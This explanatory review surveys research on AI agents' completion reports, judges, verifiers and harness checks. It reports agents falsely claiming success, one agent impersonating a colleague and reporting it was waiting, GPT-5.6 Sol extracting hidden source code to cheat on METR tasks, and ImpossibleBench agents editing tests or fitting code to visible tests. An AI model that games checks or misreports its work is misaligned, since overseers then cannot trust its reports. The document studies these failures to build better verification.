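To measure whether models can report their progress, Wang and colleagues added one instruction to the telecom tasks of tau2-bench. Every message to the simulated customer had to end with one of four tags:

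| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `NEEDS_INFO` | The agent is still gathering information |
| `READY` | The agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet |
| `POST_OBS` | Something has changed, but the task is unfinished |
| `COMPLETED` | Nothing remains to do |

A program determined the true stage without using the model's tag. It replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the resulting state. If nothing had changed, it accepted either of the first two tags, because the environment's state is the same in both stages. If something had changed but the benchmark's conditions for success did not yet hold, the right tag was `POST_OBS`. If the conditions held, the right tag was `COMPLETED`. In 20 tasks that end with a transfer to human staff, `COMPLETED` also required that the agent had made the transfer.

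Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four almost always left the tag out. The other seven supplied it at 93.2% or more of the points where it was due. The four OpenAI models among those seven show how the errors changed between generations:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
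| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models depend on how the program reads their replies. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The original program rejected the wrapped replies, so Astra scored 0% at every stage. The table shows the results after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. A harness using the original program would have received no usable report from Astra, even when the model had named the right stage.

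### From a muddled middle to running on

The older models usually erred mid-task by naming a stage that had already passed. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage that comes before any action. A loop that stopped only at `COMPLETED` would correctly have continued, but its record of the run would have been wrong, and a harness that treated `READY` as a signal to make a change might have made the same change twice.

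The remaining 10% to 18% of those wrong tags were `COMPLETED`, which would have ended the loop early. For GPT-4.1, that is roughly 9% to 17% of all its mid-task reports.

The errors were most common in tasks with several faults to repair. A model that has fixed one fault and is preparing to fix another may report its progress on the second fault, for which `READY` would be a natural choice. This is a guess, since the experiment tested only what the models reported. A wrong tag didn't always mean poor work, since GPT-5.5 gave the wrong tag at both mid-task points in one successful run.

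GPT-6 Astra made none of these mistakes at 726 mid-task points, so it never declared completion too early there. Its errors came after the task was complete, when it often reported an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash was correct in 74.1% of its mid-task reports and Claude Opus 5 in 94.7%, but both fell to about 64% after completion. Every wrong stage the three models reported after completion was an earlier one. A loop that relied on such reports would keep running after the work was done.

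Some of this apparent overrunning may be reasonable caution. Astra never reported `COMPLETED` at the 18 points that followed a transfer to human staff, where the customer's problem was still unsolved, or at 42 other points where the customer had not yet said anything to suggest that the problem was fixed. It was correct at 65 of the remaining 75 points. A human agent might also wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works. The 48.1% therefore probably makes Astra seem more likely than it is to keep working after it has good evidence of success.

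The table also cannot show that newer training caused the change. GPT-4.1 played the customer in the earlier runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash played it in the later ones, which included the newest models. If one simulated customer confirms repairs sooner than the other, the scores after completion will differ for that reason. The models also used different reasoning settings. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a ranking or as the effect of model generation alone.

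A progress tag also differs from the decision that ends a Codex Goal. The model had to include a tag in every message, but it makes one final decision about a goal and must check the evidence first. The experiment suggests what could go wrong if a harness relies on the model's reports of its own progress, but it doesn't measure how often Codex marks unfinished goals as complete.

### A controlled version of the test

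Real conversations reach each stage at different points, which makes comparisons difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, in which the conversation up to each report is a fixed script. In one example, a user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the agent has moved the meeting, it should report that the task is still in progress. It could fail by leaving out the report, sending the notifications without reporting first, breaking the required format or naming the wrong stage.

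The main test used 12 such scenarios and seven models. For six of the seven, reports were significantly more reliable at the end than at the earlier stages. The small model Qwen3.5-35B reported correctly in 97.9% of cases when the task was finished, but in only 2.9% after the first of two steps.

In most of the failures, the model either gave no report or made a tool call instead, whereas in tau2-bench many models gave a tag with the wrong stage. Telling the model the true stage barely helped, so in many cases the difficulty was in stopping to report at all. Claude Opus 5 reported correctly 98.8% of the time at the end of a StageIF task, so its lower score after completion in tau2-bench is not a fixed property of the model.

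Asking again usually recovered a missing report but did not correct a false one. When a model had left out its report, a separate question about the stage got the correct answer in 98.1% of 2,654 requests, though all of these concerned the same stage, in which the agent still needed information. When a model had already reported a wrong stage after the first step, it claimed again in all 820 follow-ups that the task was complete. Deleting the earlier false tag from the context hardly changed this. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, asking for the model's opinion again gave it no new evidence.

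The agent's role also affected its reports. Wang and colleagues took away the tool for the second step and told the agent that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The agent may have meant that it had nothing left to do itself, but a harness that reads `COMPLETED` as the end of the whole job would still record a false success.

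### What happened when the reports controlled the loop

In a final experiment, Wang and colleagues gave eight models two-step tasks and varied how a run could end. In the first arrangement, the harness read the stage tag and ended the session if the tag was missing. In the second, the agent handed control back to the user whenever a turn contained no tool call. In the third, the harness checked the true state of the task and prompted the agent to continue if work remained. They ran each arrangement 576 times, and a program checked whether both steps had taken place.

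| What controlled the run | Tasks completed | Ended because a tag was missing | Stalled with a user who had nothing to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stage tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| A turn without a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The true state of the task | 81.1% | 0% | 18.6% |

False claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs in the first arrangement. Missing tags ended far more, stopping sessions that might otherwise have continued. But the stopping rule does not account for all of the 13-percentage-point difference between the first two rows, because only the first group of agents were told to write tags. The result also varied greatly by model. Qwen3.5-35B completed 2 of its 72 tasks with the tag and 51 without it. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did better with the tag, completing 50 tasks instead of 32.

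The 81.1% in the last row depended on the harness's message, which told the agent that the task was unfinished and allowed it to fill in missing details with default values, as the user's messages did in the other two arrangements. Without that permission, the completion rate fell to 40.8%, even though the harness still had the true state of the task. The agents kept asking for details that nobody was going to provide.

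## Letting a second model decide

Asking an agent again whether it has finished gives it no new evidence. Many designers therefore use a judge, a second model that decides whether the work meets the goal. Anthropic used one in its experiments with long-running coding agents because, it reported in March 2026, agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test settles whether a page looks good, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

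A separate judge is still a language model, and it tends to grade other language models' output generously. But Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the working agent critical of its own work. The working agent can then respond to the judge's specific criticisms.

A second model might also notice evidence that the working agent ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although the log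 showed that the message had gone to the wrong person. These percentages probably overstate how much a second model would catch, because the model that annotated the 95 runs worked from a set of known failures, while a judge has to find the error without knowing that there is one.

### How Claude Code's `/goal` decides

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* gives this example of the command:

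`/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`

The lint step checks the code for simple coding and style errors. The condition also serves as the working model's first instruction. Each time that model finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast evaluator model, Claude Haiku by default. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason.

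| Verdict | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Starts another turn and passes on the reason as guidance |
| Met | Clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

Suppose the working model edits the code and runs the tests, and two fail. The evaluator returns "not yet met" and gives the failures as the reason. In the next turn all the tests pass, but the model hasn't run the lint step, so the evaluator returns "not yet met" again, with that as the reason. Once the lint output is clean, the evaluator returns "met" and the loop ends. If the tests needed a paid service that the user had no account for, the evaluator could return "impossible".

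The evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it can judge only what the working model has put in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how the model should prove success, for example by showing that `npm test` exits with code 0, and to name anything that must not change. The evidence can still mislead if the working model edits the code after the tests pass, because the conversation then shows a result for the earlier version.

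A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator judges this clause from the conversation too, so the limit depends on a model counting turns correctly. The harness handles some other cases with ordinary code. It stops the loop and returns control to the user if the working model answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. It clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. It also postpones the evaluation while a background command is still running, so that the evaluator doesn't judge unfinished work.

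The evaluator costs very little compared with the working model. But the documentation gives no false acceptance or false rejection rate for it, so a user can't tell from the documentation how far to trust a verdict of "met".

### An evaluator that uses the application

In the March experiment, the judge could examine the product itself. The harness had three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5 at first. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator built the product one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and an evaluator, the judge, decided whether each sprint passed.

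Before writing any code for a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two agents exchanged files until they agreed on what Anthropic calls a sprint contract. The contract turned a deliberately general specification into behaviour that the evaluator could test. For one sprint, which covered a level editor for games, the contract had 27 criteria. Settling the criteria first also makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards to fit what the generator has produced.

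The evaluator then used Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tested the application's server and database. It scored the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a required minimum. If any score fell below its minimum, the sprint failed, and the generator received a detailed account of the faults and tried again.

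In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

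To compare the harness with a single agent, the engineer asked each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its central feature was broken because characters on the screen did not respond to the controls. The full harness's program produced a playable game, though it had odd physics and a wall too high to jump. The full harness cost over 20 times as much.

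This was one comparison, and the person who built the harness judged it. The planner also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, while the single agent had no plan like this. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

In a related experiment on web design, the generator revised each page 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. Such a loop should keep its earlier versions, because the best one may not be the last.

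### When the evaluator is not worth its cost

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the product only at the end of a build. The generator could now reliably do some tasks alone that had needed an evaluator with Opus 4.5, so using the evaluator on them was unnecessary. The evaluator still found serious gaps in harder tasks. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

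Anthropic had already seen an earlier safeguard become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached its perceived context limit, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety". To prevent this, the harness periodically started a new agent with an empty context and a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the engineers ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

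An evaluator is harder to remove safely than a context reset, because the faults it would have caught may look like success. A developer who removes the evaluator from the loop can still run it on a sample of finished work to check whether the generator is reliable without it.

### How common false success is in customer service

The strongest published evidence against judges comes from Advani's study, which classified failed runs by their closing messages. The full collection contained 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models. The 616 false successes were 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs, and nearly all came from two of the three kinds of task.

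| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In airline and retail together, about one run in ten was a false success. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its false successes, Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

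The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can act on the system and observe its state, for example by checking whether a phone has a connection, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. It may also be low because the patterns used to identify false successes match phrases such as "refund of $50" and "your reservation is confirmed", which suit airlines and shops better than phone repairs. Because there are only 15 telecom cases, Advani treats the effect of the customer's access as a hypothesis.

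The pattern-based labels are a weakness of the whole study, although a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5%. Advani therefore repeated the count on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report, so false success is not just a product of the patterns. The percentage applies only to two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, running older models such as GPT-4o, and it excludes runs that ended without a report.

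### How judges did on the transcripts

Advani then asked five models whether the agent had completed the task. The main comparison used about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge received the runs under five different prompts. One supplied the full transcript, one removed the agent's closing message, and one left only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results. The other two supplied the full transcript with a checklist or an instruction to go through it turn by turn. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

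| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Best of the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

Advani proposes that judges reward confident closing language, such as "your refund has been processed", whether or not it is true. The judges did rate failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. That is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that admits failure has told the judge the outcome.

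In a small but more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style and left the rest of each run unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%), so confident wording can mislead a judge. But removing the closing message raised four judges' scores only slightly and lowered the fifth's, so the wording explains only part of their poor performance.

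The study also argues that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 at best, and 0.632 when the prompt included the benchmark's own task specification. These two scores are not directly comparable, because only the second comes from transcripts that included the closing message. When the closing message was included in both cases, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama's hardly changed. The specification may therefore have helped two of the three judges that received it, although differences this small could be chance in a sample of about 200 runs.

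The AppWorld test of judges adds little because Advani included only false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in every run, so a perfect judge would have rated them all as failures and scored about 0.5. The best score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that the judges failed here too.

The main result is still evidence against using these judges as the only check, though it comes from a single-author workshop paper and all five judges date from 2024 or 2025. None of the judges could query the database to see whether a refund existed.

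### What word frequencies can detect

Simple text classifiers did better on the same problem. Advani counted the words and word pairs in each run, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and trained a standard statistical model to separate false successes from real ones. On tasks not in the training data, two versions of this method scored 0.85 and 0.83, and a much larger neural network scored 0.83. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, and a judge takes about four seconds.

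The classifier has learned which wording tends to accompany false success, but it does not verify anything. That wording partly reflects how the study defined the problem, because every run labelled a false success had to contain a phrase claiming completion, while a real success did not have to. Advani tested for this by training on everything except the closing message, and the score fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. But that test allowed the same tasks to appear in both training and testing, which makes the problem easier.

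The method also transfers poorly. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70 on average. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version to 0.83, so a company would need to label some of its own runs first.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many false successes a company could catch by reviewing some runs by hand. Among 1,000 runs that are either real or false successes, about 70 are false. If the classifier flags the 100 most suspicious runs, about 50 are false successes and 50 are false alarms. By reading this tenth of the runs, reviewers find 72% of the false successes and miss 20.

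Advani reports that the best judge finds only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but this comparison is biased against the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier and nearly half of those used to test the judge. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on this proportion, so they are better evidence that the classifier outperformed the judges.

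### A judge as the final gate

A later experiment on the same benchmark had more favourable results. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a judge review each run after it ended. The judge was the same model as the worker. It saw at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database.

| Domain | Wrong runs rejected | Correct runs rejected |
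|---|---|---|
| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In retail, the share of all runs that were wrong but passed as finished fell from 57% to 21%, at a cost of less than one cent per run. This result conflicts with Advani's less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues counted any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, even if the agent had admitted that it could not do the task. A judge can reject such a run just by reading the admission, so its rejection rate for false successes alone may be lower than 61%.

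The judge accepted 48 wrong retail runs and at most 76 correct ones, so at least 39% of those it accepted were wrong. One reason, as with the weaker refund agent, is that the workers had completed only 40% of the tasks correctly.

Rejection also came too late to change the outcome. The agent had already finished acting, and the experiment gave it no chance to repair the work. If it had refunded the wrong order, a rejection would have stopped the system from reporting success but would not have reversed the refund.

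### Letting the judge inspect the result

Anthropic's evaluator could press the app's record button, which is how it found that the button captured no sound. The judges in Advani's test had only a record of what the worker had done. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction between passive judges, which score a fixed set of evidence, and active ones, which can gather more. Several recent experiments compare the two more directly.

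In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as judges with and without tools, using 516 recorded results of searches, file and database work, and office tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the worker's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could inspect. They measured the F1 score, out of 100, which combines the share of accepted results that are correct with the share of correct results that the judge accepts. With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

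Access to the evidence helped much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentation files but less than 2 on databases, where inspecting the state might seem most useful. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini scored with them. Even with tools, a judge must be able to choose what to check and interpret the results.

Screenshots can also mislead a judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which a judge accepted a screen that only resembled the right one, or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". Judges also rejected successful runs because the change, such as the deletion of a database item, was not visible on the screen.

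Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that can inspect more than what is on the screen. After an agent finishes, the verifier explores the device and writes a list of requirements, then checks each one by reading files, querying databases or examining the interface. It can use the agent's claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. In one test, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. A judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run, but the verifier rejected it after reading the device's media store.

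Both the verifier and the screenshot judge used Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows their error rates on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard):

| Tasks | Wrong runs accepted: screenshot judge | Wrong runs accepted: verifier | Correct runs rejected: screenshot judge | Correct runs rejected: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
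| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The verifier accepted far fewer wrong runs and rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. Part of its advantage comes from the 18% to 30% of runs on which it gave no verdict, which the table counts as rejections. When Sun and colleagues restricted it to the visible interface on the phone tasks, it accepted the same number of wrong runs but reached a verdict on only 45% of all runs, compared with 82% when it could also read files and databases. In that test, the extra access mainly let the verifier decide cases it would otherwise have left open.

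Newer models are also better at judging a recording. Sun and colleagues used 1,019 recorded computer tasks that people had labelled as successes or failures. Claude Opus 4.8, reading each recording once, judged 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 87.2% for the verifier Sun and colleagues built. Their verifier ran on the weaker Gemini 3 Flash and had only the same recordings. On the 284 hardest tasks, Opus scored 69.7% and the verifier 70.4%. Advani's low scores therefore should not be taken as a limit on what current judges can do with a transcript, though these tasks differ from Advani's and about three in ten verdicts on the hardest ones were wrong.

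A verifier's design can matter as much as the model it runs on. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a near-zero false acceptance rate for its own verifier, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two older ones. Running the older verifiers on the same new model improved them only modestly.

Active inspection takes time. On the phone tasks, one pass of the VeriCUA verifier took about 100 seconds and 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). That is reasonable for a single check when an agent claims to have finished a long job, but it is a lot to add after every turn, which is when `/goal` calls its evaluator.

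## Requiring evidence from outside the model

A model acting as judge still has to interpret what it finds, even if it can query a database. A stricter design uses ordinary code instead of a model to decide whether the task is finished. The code treats the agent's claim of completion as one more piece of data and ends the run only if the state of the world meets a predefined condition. For a refund, the code would check the billing system for a payment of the right amount to the right customer. This check takes almost no compute, and a confident closing message from the agent cannot change its result.

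In a small experiment, a developer tested a browser agent with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, running each model 20 times on each of four short web tasks. When the agent stopped, code checked the page against a success condition that the agent had never received. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success although the condition was not met. It never reported failure. In a separate run with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent logged in to a site, noted that the "Logout" link proved its success, then clicked it. Its final message cited the "Login" link, which had just reappeared, as evidence that it had logged in.

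The rate is weak evidence about agents in general. Both models passed the login task every time but failed 77 of 80 runs on two of the other tasks, possibly in part because the instructions did not match the hidden condition. When the developer broke the session halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

### A certificate for finishing

An answer built from several tool results, such as how much a shop's sales rose from May to June, is harder to check than a single condition on a web page. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a design for this case called evidence-carrying termination, which lets an agent finish only if every required part of its answer traces back to a recorded tool result. The design divides the process among four components.

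1. The task contract lists what a finished answer must contain. Here it requires one value, the change in sales, for this shop and these two months. It permits one calculation, a subtraction, and sets a tolerance for rounding. The agent cannot write or alter the contract during the run.
2. The ledger holds a receipt for each tool result. Trusted code records the value, the call that produced it, whether the call succeeded, and which shop and month it covers.
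3. The certificate is the agent's proposal to stop. It might give a rise of $800, cite the receipts for May ($4,200) and June ($5,000), and name subtraction as the calculation. It also carries digests of the task description and the ledger. A digest is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes, so these tie the certificate to one task and one run.
4. The verifier is an ordinary program. It compares the digests, confirms that no required value is missing, and checks that the cited receipts exist, come from successful calls and cover the right shop and months. It then repeats the subtraction. If everything matches, it returns COMPLETE. Otherwise it returns CONTINUE with a reason.

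The check on dates would have failed if the agent had fetched July's sales instead of June's, and the repeated subtraction would have failed if it had reported a rise of $900. A failed certificate doesn't show that the task is impossible, so deciding when the agent is stuck requires a separate rule.

Liu tested the verifier on 48 tasks built from invented data, such as looking up a value, ranking items or recognising that data was missing. Each task had one sound version, in which the agent had everything it needed to finish, and eight faulty ones. In the faulty versions, the agent

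- signalled completion without an answer,
- cited evidence about something else,
- relied on a response that contained an error despite its success status,
- used the wrong entity or date,
- left out a required value,
- altered a value after retrieving it,
- cited a receipt that did not exist, or
- repeated a call when another route was open.

Liu kept 12 tasks for development and reported results on the other 36, which gave 288 faulty versions and 36 sound ones:

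| What decided whether to stop | Faulty versions accepted (of 288) | Sound versions not accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| A critic taken from an existing system | 252 | 0 |
| A model that read the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A program that knew the right answers | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

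Liu chose faults that match the verifier's checks, which makes the zero less impressive. The program that had the right answers still accepted half of the faulty versions, probably because four of the eight faults spoil the evidence but leave the answer correct. The completions counted in the table are therefore unsupported, but some would have given the user a correct answer.

A second experiment, in which agents could act on the verifier's reasons, is more informative. Liu used 24 new tasks and set two aside because they tested the limits of the design. When a run began with evidence missing, the existing system's controller stopped without support in 40 of 66 runs, the model that read the full record did so in 18, and evidence-carrying termination did so in none. When Liu included the runs that began with all the evidence, evidence-carrying termination reached a supported answer in 97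 of 132 runs, slightly more than the controller's 92. On three kinds of fault outside the original eight, it made no unsupported stops in 18 runs, and the controller made 6. The extra checking added about one turn, 4,653 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

Liu used only synthetic tasks and one model setup. The design is also limited, regardless of test size, because the certificate shows that an answer follows from the ledger but not that the ledger is true. If the tool that returned half of the revenue table had recorded its result as a valid receipt, a certificate for the wrong total could have passed.

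### When the service returns a wrong answer

An API, the interface through which a program queries a service, can misread a request and still report success. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs and found three kinds of silent fault:

- Ten APIs ignored a filter whose name was wrong and returned the count without it. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.
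- Three ignored a filter whose value contained a mistake, such as a badly written date.
- Six of the 14 that they could test returned fewer records than the request asked for, because it exceeded the page limit, and gave no error.

Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one of these faults. To measure what agents do with such results, Dip and colleagues built a separate benchmark, a catalogue of 400 invented records. They could switch faults on and knew every correct count. The agent had to report how many records met two or three conditions. Without protection, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault.

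Each faulty response looked normal, so nothing in it could reveal the problem. The harness therefore sent further queries and tested whether the counts were consistent:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose 100 records passed quality control, and 30 of those came from tumours. A working API returns 30 for "passed and tumour", 70 for "passed and not tumour", and 100 for "passed". If the API ignores the tumour filter, it returns 100 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 200 instead of 100.

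The experiment then varied what happened after a failed check:

| Arrangement | Wrong answers under faults | Range across the seven models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| It warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| It withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

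The warning changed very little. The agents responded to it but usually gave the number anyway. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 when nothing was wrong and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" made much more difference, as in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, where a single sentence let the model report a failed retrieval. But when no check pointed out the fault, a similar prompt left 73.3% of answers wrong.

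In the last arrangement, the harness repeated a suspicious request once and accepted only a count that passed the check. If the second count also failed, the harness removed it from the response and recorded that the count could not be determined. The outcome then depended very little on which model did the work.

Dip and colleagues also gave a judge the power to block results. The extra queries then reduced the share of wrong answers from 70.8% to 6.1%. When the same judge could only advise, the extra queries hardly helped, and 71.2% of answers were wrong.

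The harness withheld counts but did not help the agent find the correct ones. In runs with faults, it reduced the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other runs ended with "cannot be determined". It had turned false successes into reported failures. If a quarter of all runs had a fault, an agent with the harness would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unprotected agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

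Newer models also needed the check, though a warning helped one of them more than the others. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than any of the open models. A warning alone reduced this to 11.3%, but two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, still gave wrong counts in 53.9% and 63.2% of runs after a warning. When the harness withheld the count, all three gave wrong counts in at most 1.4% of runs.

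The result was less complete on real services. Dip and colleagues had the open models use nine of the public APIs with documentation that misnamed one filter. The full system cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, and here it also raised correct answers, from 3.5% to 69.5%. But nearly all of the gain came from a simpler check, which compared each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejected unknown names. On its own, that check left 21.0% of answers wrong. A company could add it before trying anything more elaborate.

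A consistency check also misses any fault that keeps the counts consistent. For example, if a service treats "contains the word" as "equals the word" in every query, the counts still add up. Dip and colleagues wrote six fault types after finishing the method, and on these, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative that tried to repair the count by another route did worse on these faults and labelled 49 wrong counts as verified.

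### Passing the check without doing the task

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a coding agent can often influence the check, because the tests are among the files it can read or edit.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

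When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. All three come from the same runs, so they differ because of a judgement about which passes were legitimate. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the lowest estimate too high.

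*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour more directly by giving agents tests that contradicted the instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass was cheating. On tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. These rates apply only when a model has no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often it cheats on tasks it could solve.

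Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test's inputs and returned the expected values. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes the first behaviour as tampering with the test and the second as fitting the work to visible tests. The second leaves the test file untouched, so checking that file for changes won't detect it.

Some models cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end the run by flagging a faulty task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

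### When the test is wrong

A check can give the wrong result even when nobody games it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Hidden tests check the solutions, and three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, and OpenAI concluded that these tests reject working solutions.

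In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the problem description, so a program that solved the problem with a different function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One description specified a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that made three repairs.

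The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model often failed, where bad tests are most likely. That is about 82 problems, so roughly 16% of the full set of 500 would be faulty even if all the others were sound.

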